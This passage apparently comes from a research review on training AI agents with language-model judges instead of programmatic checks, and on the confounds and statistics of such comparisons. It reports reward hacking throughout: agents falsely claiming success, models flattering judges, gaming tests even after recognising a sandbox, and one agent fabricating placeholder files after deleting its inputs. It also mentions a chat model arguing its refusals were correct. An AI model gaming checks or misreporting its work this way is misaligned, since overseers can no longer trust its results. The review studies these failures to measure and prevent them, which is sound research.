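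These figures show that agents already make false claims and that judges tend to reward those claims, so training could reinforce the behaviour. Advani didn't train any agents, so the figures can't show that judges cause false claims.

Some direct evidence comes from training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict how a software environment will respond to an agent's action, with a judge scoring each prediction. The model learned to praise its own output and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Its developers responded by clearly separating the prediction from everything else the model writes. The chat model that Liu and colleagues trained went further and argued that its refusals were correct.

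The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) studies loops that repeatedly and automatically revise an agent's instructions to improve a judge's score. In one case the score rose because the wording had moved closer to the judge's, while the agent's precision at finding defects did not change. The judge agreed with people on 80% of cases in the small set used to tune it, but on only 51.9% across the full set of 54 repositories.

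### Which weakness does training find first?

A judge can have many weaknesses that training never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, worked out how to predict which weakness a model will exploit first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with several judges given the reference answer. A hidden program scored the same outputs without affecting the reward.

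The researchers tracked 14 kinds of empty answer that contain no mathematics but that some judges accept. They calculated each one's exposure:

exposure = attempts per training step × share of attempts that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose there are 256 attempts per training step. A trick that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time will succeed about 3.1 times per step on average. A trick that appears in 0.5% and fools the judge 90% of the time will succeed about 1.2 times. Training should therefore favor the first trick, even though the second fools the judge more reliably.

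The model exploited its judge in 12 of 36 main runs. In all 12, the first trick to take off was the one with the highest exposure, as predicted. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first trick in only 6 of them. In the main runs, no trick with an exposure below 1.92 took off within 300 steps.

When Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one of the tricks, the model exploited another, the one they had predicted, in at least three of four runs.

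All 12 cases came from hard problems, which the starting model solved only once or twice in eight tries. This is because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts. In a group of eight, an empty answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only accepted attempt, but only +0.38 if six honest attempts also pass.

However, Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the model by fine-tuning it on examples. The original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and without the fine-tuning, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. This suggests that a judge with a few odd weaknesses is often safe.

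Unlike planted tricks, false claims of success appear without researchers introducing them. If an agent makes 64 attempts per step, fails 80% of them, and falsely claims success in 45% of the failures, a judge that accepts 30% of those claims will accept about 7 per step, or about 520 over 75 steps. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, tricks began to spread quickly after 234 to 804 rewarded uses. This comparison is only a rough warning, because those numbers come from short mathematics answers and may not carry over to agents, and because false claims vary much more than a fixed empty answer does.

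### Requirements that the program leaves out

Judges can also detect things that a program never checks. In examples from *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), customer-service agents did what the customer asked and passed the benchmark's environment check. A GPT-6 Sol judge deemed the work complete but rejected the conversations because the agents had sent messages and called tools in the same turn, which the shop's policy forbids. An agent trained on the check alone could break that rule every time and still get full reward.

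These omissions may be widespread. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues that found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench. Neither study tested whether an agent trained on a judge's verdicts would learn the procedures.

The clearest training experiment on this point is the spacecraft test in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, where a small control network had to land a spacecraft on the left half of the pad. The hand-written reward omits that requirement, but the judge, a small Gemini model, was given it in ordinary language. Every 20 steps, the judge ranked text descriptions of the flights still in progress, and training used only those rankings.

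The experiment also had arms that show what a perfect signal would achieve. One used a numerical reward that takes off 80 points for ending on the right. Another replaced the judge's rankings with correct comparisons based on that reward. The last column is a rough estimate, which multiplies the landing rate by the share that ended on the left:

| Training signal | Landed | Crashed | Ended on the left, among flights that didn't crash | Landed on the left, estimated |
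|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 81% | 5% | 52% | 42% |
| Reward that includes the requirement | 71% | 5% | 67% | 48% |
| Correct comparisons, every 20 steps | 92% | 2% | 80% | 74% |
| Judge's rankings, every 20 steps | 27% | 30% | 99% | 27% |

With the hand-written reward, the craft met the requirement about half the time, as it would by chance. With the judge, it met the requirement on almost every flight that didn't crash, in all five training runs, but it landed far less often than with the hand-written reward. By the estimate in the last column, the hand-written reward still produced more flights that both landed and met the requirement.

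The judge had trouble ranking early crashes, which kept the landing rate down. In a first attempt, the descriptions left out the craft's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground, and every flight ended in a crash. Adding those details made landings possible.

The hand-written arm used PPO, while the judge arm used a new method that learns from comparisons, so the training algorithm changed along with the reward. The fairer baseline is the arm trained on correct comparisons, which used the same method as the judge arm. The fall in landings from 92% to 27% therefore comes mainly from the judge's mistakes. The size of the fall is uncertain because the five judge-trained runs varied widely, with a confidence interval of 32 points either side of the average.

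The landing count may also understate how well the judge-trained craft performed. It counts 27% of flights as landings and leaves out another 43% that ran into the time limit. In a separate test, the craft was already standing still on both legs in 76% of such endings, but the game didn't count a landing because the engines were still firing slightly. The stated goal was to come to rest on the pad, with no mention of the engines, so the hand-written reward includes a condition that the goal doesn't. If the judge-trained craft behaved similarly, about 60% of its flights ended safely on the ground.

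### Small changes in how a software agent works

Step-by-step judging should also be able to teach a software agent better working habits. Wu and colleagues give the most detailed figures, from the 14-billion-parameter agent that ranked its own failed attempts while the tests decided success. They compared 1,500 of its attempts with 1,500 by the agent trained on tests alone.

They report no error bars for these habits. The last two columns are a rough estimate that treats each share as a yes-or-no result over 1,500 attempts:

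| Habit | Tests alone | Tests plus self-ranking | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a relevant file before the first edit | 73.3% | 74.8% | 1.6 points | 0.9 |
| Followed a search with a related edit | 46.5% | 49.4% | 1.8 points | 1.6 |
| Ran a test after editing | 30.1% | 31.1% | 1.7 points | 0.6 |
| Repeated a command | 20.9% | 20.8% | 1.5 points | 0.1 |

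These differences are all smaller than about two standard errors, so they are hard to tell from chance. The average number of tests per attempt rose from 0.75 to 0.80, which could also be chance.

The largest change was in searching. The agent with self-ranking searched 4.06 times per attempt instead of 4.74, a drop of 14%. This is probably not sampling noise, since the number of searches would have to vary enormously between attempts to produce it by chance. It is unclear whether the drop is an improvement, because the agent could have found the right file sooner or given up looking. The figures come from only one trained agent per arm, so the difference could also be a peculiarity of that training run.

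The judge was told to treat repeated identical actions as a bad sign, yet the agent repeated itself as often as before. The judge's preferences slightly improved the agent's success rate but did not visibly teach it the habits the judge was told to prefer. By contrast, Han and colleagues' checklist, which penalised wasteful reruns, reduced their agents' token use.

### Agents exploit tests and rules too

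Agents also learn to exploit loopholes in programmatic checks. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. Their setup was the reverse of Wan and colleagues', with programs supplying the reward and a language model auditing the results.

Models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters were trained with GRPO on requests with checkable constraints, such as including exactly five numbers in the answer. The programs checked only these constraints. Averaged over five configurations, the share of constraints satisfied on a standard benchmark rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while answer quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Quality fell in all five configurations.

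A model can pass a programmatic check by meeting the constraint and neglecting the question. In one reported example, a DeepSeek model explained the answer well when asked only the question. When the prompt also required five numbers, it replied with little more than those numbers, and the program gave that reply full credit.

Yoon and colleagues addressed this without a judge, by adding a small bonus if an answer is about as likely, given the request alone, as the answers the model gave before training. With this bonus, constraint satisfaction rose to 34.6% and quality stayed at 4.6. Constraint satisfaction rose less than it did without the bonus, but the models kept answering the question. They gave single replies without tools, and Yoon and colleagues didn't train a matching model on a judge's reward.

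Wei, Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of reward in their question-answering experiment. The model trained with a string comparison learned to answer almost no questions, while the model trained with a language-model verifier and the same reward values did not.

For agents, most of the recent evidence comes from testing finished models. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks that let an agent raise its score without improving its solution. Agents built on seven models took an illegitimate route in 57.1% of runs, with rates from 20.8% for a Kimi model to 76.1% for a Claude model. Adding a rule about validation to the prompt reduced the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Language-model judges classified the runs, so these rates include their errors.

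*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) also finds that frontier coding models differ widely in how readily they game hidden tests. Some continue even after identifying their environment as a sandboxed benchmark. Developers combine many kinds of training, so neither study can show that test rewards caused the behaviour.

*Tmax* (2026) includes a light review of one agent's attempts at terminal tasks after reinforcement learning, which found two clear cases of the agent trying to exploit the evaluation. In one, the agent accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names and typed in the results by hand. It noted in its reasoning that the evaluation would probably check only the final state. Both attempts scored zero. The study doesn't report how often the untrained model did the same.

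A judge can be useful for catching agents that game their tests even if it would make a poor reward. On the clear-cut problems in *EvilGenie* (2025), which tests coding agents for this behaviour, GPT-5 wrongly flagged an agent once and missed no known cases. Hidden extra tests added little to detection. These were short programming-contest problems, though, and *EvilGenie* predicts that detection will be harder in large code bases, where earlier work found that judges did substantially worse.

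## Which confounds affect these comparisons, and how are they handled?

A confound is a difference between the arms of an experiment, other than the one under study, that could produce the result by itself. Every experiment above that trains one copy of an agent on a programmatic reward and another on a judge has at least one confound. If a confound favours the losing arm, the winner's lead is more convincing, but if it favours the winner, removing it can reverse the ranking.

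### The outcome measure is also one arm's reward

Suppose agent A completes 40% of a set of web tasks but answers in full sentences, so a strict check recognises only 60% of its successes. Agent B completes 35%, but it trained on that check and learned to give bare answers, so the check recognises 90% of its successes. B then scores 31.5% and A scores 24%, although A completes more tasks.

In Wan and colleagues' desktop experiment, this bias favours the script-trained agents, yet the agents trained with SeekJudge did better on average. In MMSearch-R1, it favours the winning agent, because GPT-4o both rewarded that agent and graded its final answers.

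Testing on new tasks removes part of the problem, because an agent can't have memorised how to satisfy a script it has never seen. On Impress, the script-trained agent led only on the tasks it had trained on. But habits such as answering in a certain format carry over to new tasks. Having people score the final attempts without knowing which training method produced them solves the whole problem.

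### A graded score against a pass or a fail

Judges often give graded scores, while programmatic rewards are usually pass or fail. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much this difference can matter, using an experiment without a judge. Their agents write programs in Dafny, a language with a proof checker, along with proofs that the programs meet a written specification for every possible input. The checker lists any parts of a proof it can't confirm.

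One arm earned 1 for a complete proof and 0 otherwise. The other earned the weighted share of required facts that the checker confirmed, plus a bonus of 2 for a complete proof. If a program must guarantee four things of equal weight and the checker confirms three, the graded reward is 0.75, while a complete proof earns 3. The graded reward also subtracts points from an agent that weakens the specification or assumes what it should prove. These are the shares of held-out programs with a complete proof, for a 35-billion-parameter model:

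| Reward used in training | Writing the proof for given code | Writing the code and the proof |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Pass or fail | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The finer scale made little difference on the easier task but a 22.5-point difference on the harder one. If the graded reward had come from a judge, researchers could easily have attributed the whole gap to the judge.

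Wan and colleagues partly addressed this problem by reducing SeekJudge's output to pass or fail, and it kept about two-thirds of its lead on Impress. They didn't train an agent on scripts that give partial credit, so a graded program might have matched SeekJudge. For software agents, CodeLift's weighted groups of tests could provide a partial-credit reward.

### Judges that have already seen the answer

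A judge that depends on the programmatic check can look like a replacement for it. Shum and colleagues trained their verifier on test results, and Wu and colleagues gave their judge both the test result and the developers' patch. Neither experiment shows how the judge would perform in a project with no tests and no known fix.

This confound can also combine with a biased outcome measure. Wan and colleagues fitted SeekJudge's trajectory score to the scripts' verdicts. If the scripts wrongly reject some correct results, the fitted score can reject them too. An agent trained on that score can then learn to avoid those results, and so do better when the scripts evaluate it. The bias in favour of the script-trained agents is therefore smaller than it first appears.

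The agent trained without those labels still beat the script-trained one, but that test covers one starting model on one group of tasks. The replacement fit also used some programmatic labels, because one of its three data collections, OmniGUIRewardBench, takes its labels from rules. CUAJudge and OS-Themis received no fitting, so some of SeekJudge's lead over them may come from its fitting.

The cleanest remedy is to train one arm with a judge that gets only the information available on a task with no programmatic check. In a second arm, the judge can also get the reference answer or test results, and the difference between the two arms measures the effect of that information.

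### Tasks without a check drop out

A comparison of two rewards normally uses tasks that both can score. This leaves out the tasks for which researchers most want a judge, and it can bias the result in either direction. Tasks with a clear programmatic check may also be easier to judge, so the comparison may overstate how well the judge works on other tasks. But a judge could be used to train the agent on many more tasks, and a comparison on the same tasks ignores that advantage. SWE-Gym, for example, has about 27 times as many issues in its raw form as in its executable form.

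He et al. found that their judge's lead over the rule on web tasks was much larger when the judge could also use data that the rule couldn't score.

The smaller figure shows which reward is more informative on the same examples, and the larger one shows which approach trains a better agent from all the data it can use. A good study would report both and have people score some final attempts at tasks that no program can check.

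### Different feedback during the attempt

Agents learn from what they observe during an attempt and from the reward at the end, and experiments that replace tests with a model sometimes change both. SWE-World's agents received simulated command output as well as a simulated test result. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the judge-trained agent learned only from the opening turns of each attempt. If an agent trained in such a setup performs poorly, the cause could be a bad reward or bad observations.

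The feedback an agent receives during training can affect results considerably. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran, et al., 2025) tested 1,370 training configurations for web agents, some of which gave the agent an error message after each invalid action. The messages helped agents that began reinforcement learning straight from a general-purpose model, but not agents that had first learned to imitate a stronger model.

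An agent can change the environment for later agents. On WorkArena, a set of office tasks in business software, some agents with administrator rights edited the home page to add a direct link to an order form. The edit stayed in place after the attempt ended, and later agents failed because the page had changed. If two arms of a comparison share a site like this, one arm's shortcuts can lower the other's score, so each attempt needs a fresh copy of the environment.

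Ma and colleagues kept the feedback nearly constant, since agents in both arms could run the proof checker during an attempt and read its list of failures. However, each arm also had a frozen helper model that repaired proofs, and the pass-or-fail arm's helper had itself trained on a pass-or-fail reward. The difference in helpers can't explain most of the gap, because the graded arm reached 88.7% without a helper, 17.7 points above the pass-or-fail arm with one.

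### Scale, tuning and the choice of checkpoint

Two rewards can rank attempts identically and still train an agent at different speeds if their scales differ. Standard GRPO removes differences in scale by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but some versions only subtract the group's mean. Suppose a judge gives four attempts 0.6 and four attempts 0.4, while a test passes the first four and fails the rest. In those versions, the judge's advantages are ±0.1 and the test's are ±0.5, so the agent trained with the judge learns as if its learning rate were much lower.

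Any choice of settings favors some training setups over others. Vattikonda and colleagues found that whether the division helped depended on how much imitation training the agent had already had, and so did the best discount rate, which sets how much a delayed reward counts. Rates above 0.9 worked well for agents with little or no imitation training, and a rate of around 0.5 worked well for agents with a lot of it. Reusing settings tuned on one reward puts the other at a disadvantage.

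Extra tuning can also make a new method look better than it is. Wu and colleagues tried three formulas for turning their judge's rankings into bonuses. The simplest gave a resolve rate of 32.0%, the next 32.6% and the final one 33.2%, against 31.0% for tests alone. The lead ranges from 1.0 to 2.2 points depending on the formula, and they compared the formulas on the same benchmark they used for their main result.

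Reporting the best checkpoint of each run biases the comparison toward the reward whose scores vary more between checkpoints. The best of five independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose two arms both average 30%, but the standard deviation between checkpoints is 1 point in one arm and 3 points in the other. The best of five checkpoints will average about 31.2% in the first arm and 33.5% in the second, even though neither reward is better.

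Ma and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest held-out score in every run, which inflates the scores. They apply the same rule to both arms, and the inflation is far too small to explain a gap of 22.5 points, but it could easily explain the 1.5-point gap on the easier task. Wan and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over five fixed checkpoints. The general remedy is to give every arm the same number of tuning trials, choose the checkpoint on separate validation tasks, and use the test tasks only once.

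### Too few training runs

Between repeated runs of the same arm, test success in Wan and colleagues' experiment had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The uncertainty in a comparison follows from that number:

- The difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.0 × √2, or 2.8 points.
- Averaged over three task groups for one starting model, the standard error is 2.8 ÷ √3, or 1.6 points.
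- Averaged over all six combinations of model and task group, it is 2.8 ÷ √6, or 1.15 points.

These are the main gaps in their experiment measured against that noise. The ratios come from the unrounded gaps:

| Comparison on held-out tasks | Gap in points | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge minus scripts, all six combinations | +3.3 | 1.15 | 2.8 |
| SeekJudge minus scripts, UI-TARS only | +5.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
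| SeekJudge minus scripts, Qwen3-VL only | +1.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| CUAJudge minus scripts, all six | −1.7 | 1.15 | −1.5 |
| OS-Themis minus scripts, all six | −2.5 | 1.15 | −2.1 |
| Pass-or-fail SeekJudge minus scripts, UI-TARS on Impress | +5.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Adding step scores to SeekJudge's continuous score, UI-TARS on Impress | +5.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

A difference usually has to be about two standard errors to be taken seriously. SeekJudge's average gain over the scripts meets that threshold, but its gain with Qwen3-VL alone does not. The gains with Qwen3-VL and UI-TARS differ by 3.6 points, with a standard error of 2.3, so the experiment doesn't show that SeekJudge helps UI-TARS more. The results that separate the judge's effect from the effect of its finer scores fall just short of the threshold.

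Even the average gain is less certain than a ratio of 2.8 suggests, because the standard deviation of 2.0 points is estimated from only three pairs of runs. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 7.5 points. A test that accounts for this uncertainty gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the average gain, compared with 0.005 if the standard deviation were well measured.

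SeekJudge's lead over the scripts was 3.5, 8.4 and 3.3 points with UI-TARS on Chrome, Impress and operating-system tasks, and 6.1, 0.9 and −2.5 points with Qwen3-VL. If these six gaps are treated as a sample of possible models and task groups, they average 3.3 points with a standard error of about 1.6, and the p-value is about 0.09. It is reasonable to believe that SeekJudge trained agents at least as well as the scripts did, but the evidence that it trained better ones is weaker.

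The operating-system tasks may be noisier than the rest. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues kept SeekJudge but added each step's score to that step's own advantage instead of averaging the scores over the attempt. On the operating-system tasks, this lowered UI-TARS's success by 10.0 points and raised Qwen3-VL's by 10.3. The change may have opposite effects on the two models, but noise is a simpler explanation because the group has only 12 test tasks.

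A standard formula gives the number of training runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the 5% significance level:

runs per arm = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ gain)²

If the standard deviation between runs is 2.0 points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 3 runs per arm, 3.3 points takes 6, 2 points takes 16, and 1.5 points takes 28. Most differences between rewards in software-agent experiments are 2 or 3 points. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, says a single run is enough to measure training speed but not a 2-point gain in accuracy.

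### Repeated evaluation does not replace repeated training

The ± that many papers print after each score often reflects only repeated tests of one trained agent, as in Wu and colleagues' figures, though readers may take it as the uncertainty in the comparison. In Vattikonda and colleagues' results table, it averages the within-run errors of two selected runs.

The two sources of noise add up as variances:

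variance of a reported score = training variance + (evaluation variance ÷ number of evaluations)

Suppose an agent's score has a standard deviation of 2.0 points between training runs and 1.5 points between evaluations of the same trained agent. The total standard deviation is 2.5 points with one evaluation per agent, 2.2 when three are averaged and 2.0 when a hundred are averaged. After a few evaluations, testing the same agent again reduces the total very little.

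Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, show an extreme case. They trained a 35-billion-parameter computer-use agent to correct specific mistakes. In one, the agent failed to click the "Remote" filter on a copy of a job site because it wrongly believed the filter was on. Training combined a reward from a judge with imitation of the action the judge suggested. They measured the share of held-out screens on which the agent took the correct action.

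Over five training runs, the shares for the "Remote" filter were 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. Retesting any one of these agents gave the same result, so evaluation variance was close to zero. A researcher who trained only once could have reported almost any of these numbers with a tiny error bar. Sahu and Pandey's earlier draft had reported 0 successes out of 14 and concluded that training couldn't teach the agent this correction.

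They then separated the sources of variance by training on three independent batches of data with eight random seeds each. For the "Remote" filter, the batch accounted for 48% of the variance and the seed for at most 10%, and most of the rest was variation between runs that neither explained. Changing only the seed would have missed most of the uncertainty. Drawing smaller samples from a single batch also understated it, cutting the measured deviation from 0.36 to 0.18.

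This was a small study, and taking the right action on a fixed screen is a narrower outcome than completing a task. Sahu and Pandey estimate that, with a deviation of about 0.3, a single-run comparison would make a real 7.7-point gain look like a loss 33% to 44% of the time. Wan and colleagues' success rates vary much less. With their deviation of 2.0 points, a comparison between two single runs would show a real 3.3-point gain as a loss about 12% of the time, and a real 1.5-point gain as a loss about 30% of the time.

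Other agent experiments also found less training noise. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three nearly identical reinforcement-learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent. The runs differed by about 1.6 points on one set of benchmarks and 2.0 on another, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 1 point. Scores on individual benchmarks with 50 to 127 tasks varied by 2.7 to 5.3 points, mostly because of evaluation noise. Repeated evaluation helps reduce that noise, especially on small benchmarks, but it doesn't address variation between training runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine evaluation runs per agent, without accounting for variation in training.

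Wu and colleagues' 2.2-point gain is about 1.6 standard errors if their software agents also vary by about 1 point between training runs, and 0.8 if they vary by 2 points. Shum and colleagues' 3-point gain has a similar weakness. The lead on four other benchmarks makes it unlikely that the gain came from a lucky choice of test issues, but the same trained agents produced all of those results, so one lucky training run could have raised every score.

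*Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, with three training runs each. It measures how strongly the model's behaviour depended on its stated reasoning. The accuracy runs gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness runs gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Every run's result was statistically significant against its own controls, but the runs differed from one another by more than the two objectives did. With only one run per objective, either could have appeared better.

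Repeating the training is feasible for smaller agents. *SD-Search* (2026) trained search agents built on a 3-billion-parameter model five times per method. The new method averaged 42.8% and an earlier reinforcement-learning method 40.4%, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard error of the difference is about 0.5 points, so even a 2.4-point lead is convincing. *DAGent* (2026) reports three runs for each of six variants of a research agent built on an 8-billion-parameter model, and no single run reversed the ranking of the two training methods. For larger software agents, where one run can take a week, researchers may have to accept wider error bars.

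### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of the best-documented experiments combines all the controls:

| Control | Wan and colleagues | Shum and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates reward source from granularity | Partly, on Impress | No | No | Tests granularity only |
| Keeps the check's information from the judge | Partly, in one extra run | No | No | No judge |
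| Includes a random-reward arm | No | No | Yes | No |
| Repeats training | Three pairs of runs | Not in the main results | No, repeats evaluation only | Not in the main results |
| Logs both rewards on the same attempts | Yes, in the judged arms | Not in the main results | Tests and rankings | No judge |
| Has people score the final attempts blind | No | No | No | No |

Wan and colleagues' desktop set-up would be a good place to run the missing experiment, because its runs are fairly cheap. Each took about a day on eight A100 processors. Four arms would cross the source of the reward with its granularity:

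| Source | Pass or fail | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The script's usual verdict | The share of the task's requirements that the script confirms |
| Judge | A score above a fixed threshold | The full score |

Before training, the researchers would set the judge's threshold so that it accepts the same share of the starting agent's attempts as the script does. Otherwise, a stricter judge would leave more groups of attempts with no successes, giving the agent less to learn from. The judge would have no access to the script's verdicts and would be fitted only on human labels from other tasks.

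A fifth arm would receive random rewards. The simplest version shuffles the judge's graded scores among the eight attempts in each group, so the rewards have the same spread but contain no information. Wu and colleagues' random bonuses did not help their agent, but nobody has run this control on desktop tasks. If the shuffled scores also improve the agent, the information in the rewards can't explain all the improvement in the other arms.

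Another useful arm would train an agent on the script's verdicts, with some flipped at random to match the judge's error rates. If this agent did better on new tasks than the one trained on clean verdicts, SeekJudge might lead because its mistakes prevent memorisation.

Five training runs for each of the five main arms on each of the three task groups would total 75 runs, compared with 24 in Wan and colleagues' main comparison. If the standard deviation is 2.0 points, the average effects of the reward's source and granularity would each have a standard error of about 0.5, and the experiment could detect effects of about 1.5 points. It could detect whether graded scores help more when they come from a judge than from a program only if the difference were at least about 3 points. The researchers should first repeat one arm to check the standard deviation, because a value of 4 points would double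 the standard errors and the detectable differences.

Both the script and the judge should score every training attempt in every arm. Wan and colleagues used both scores when a judge supplied the reward, which showed that CUAJudge's pass rate was inflated. They did not report how SeekJudge would have scored the script-trained agent's attempts. Those scores could reveal habits that satisfy a script without completing the task, though people would have to settle disagreements between the script and the judge.

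Finally, people who don't know which reward each agent trained on should score its attempts at the held-out tasks. If every final agent attempts each task once, there will be 1,450 attempts to score, slightly more than the 1,302 that Lù and colleagues' six experts labelled. The scorers will make some mistakes, but blind scoring should spread them evenly across the arms.
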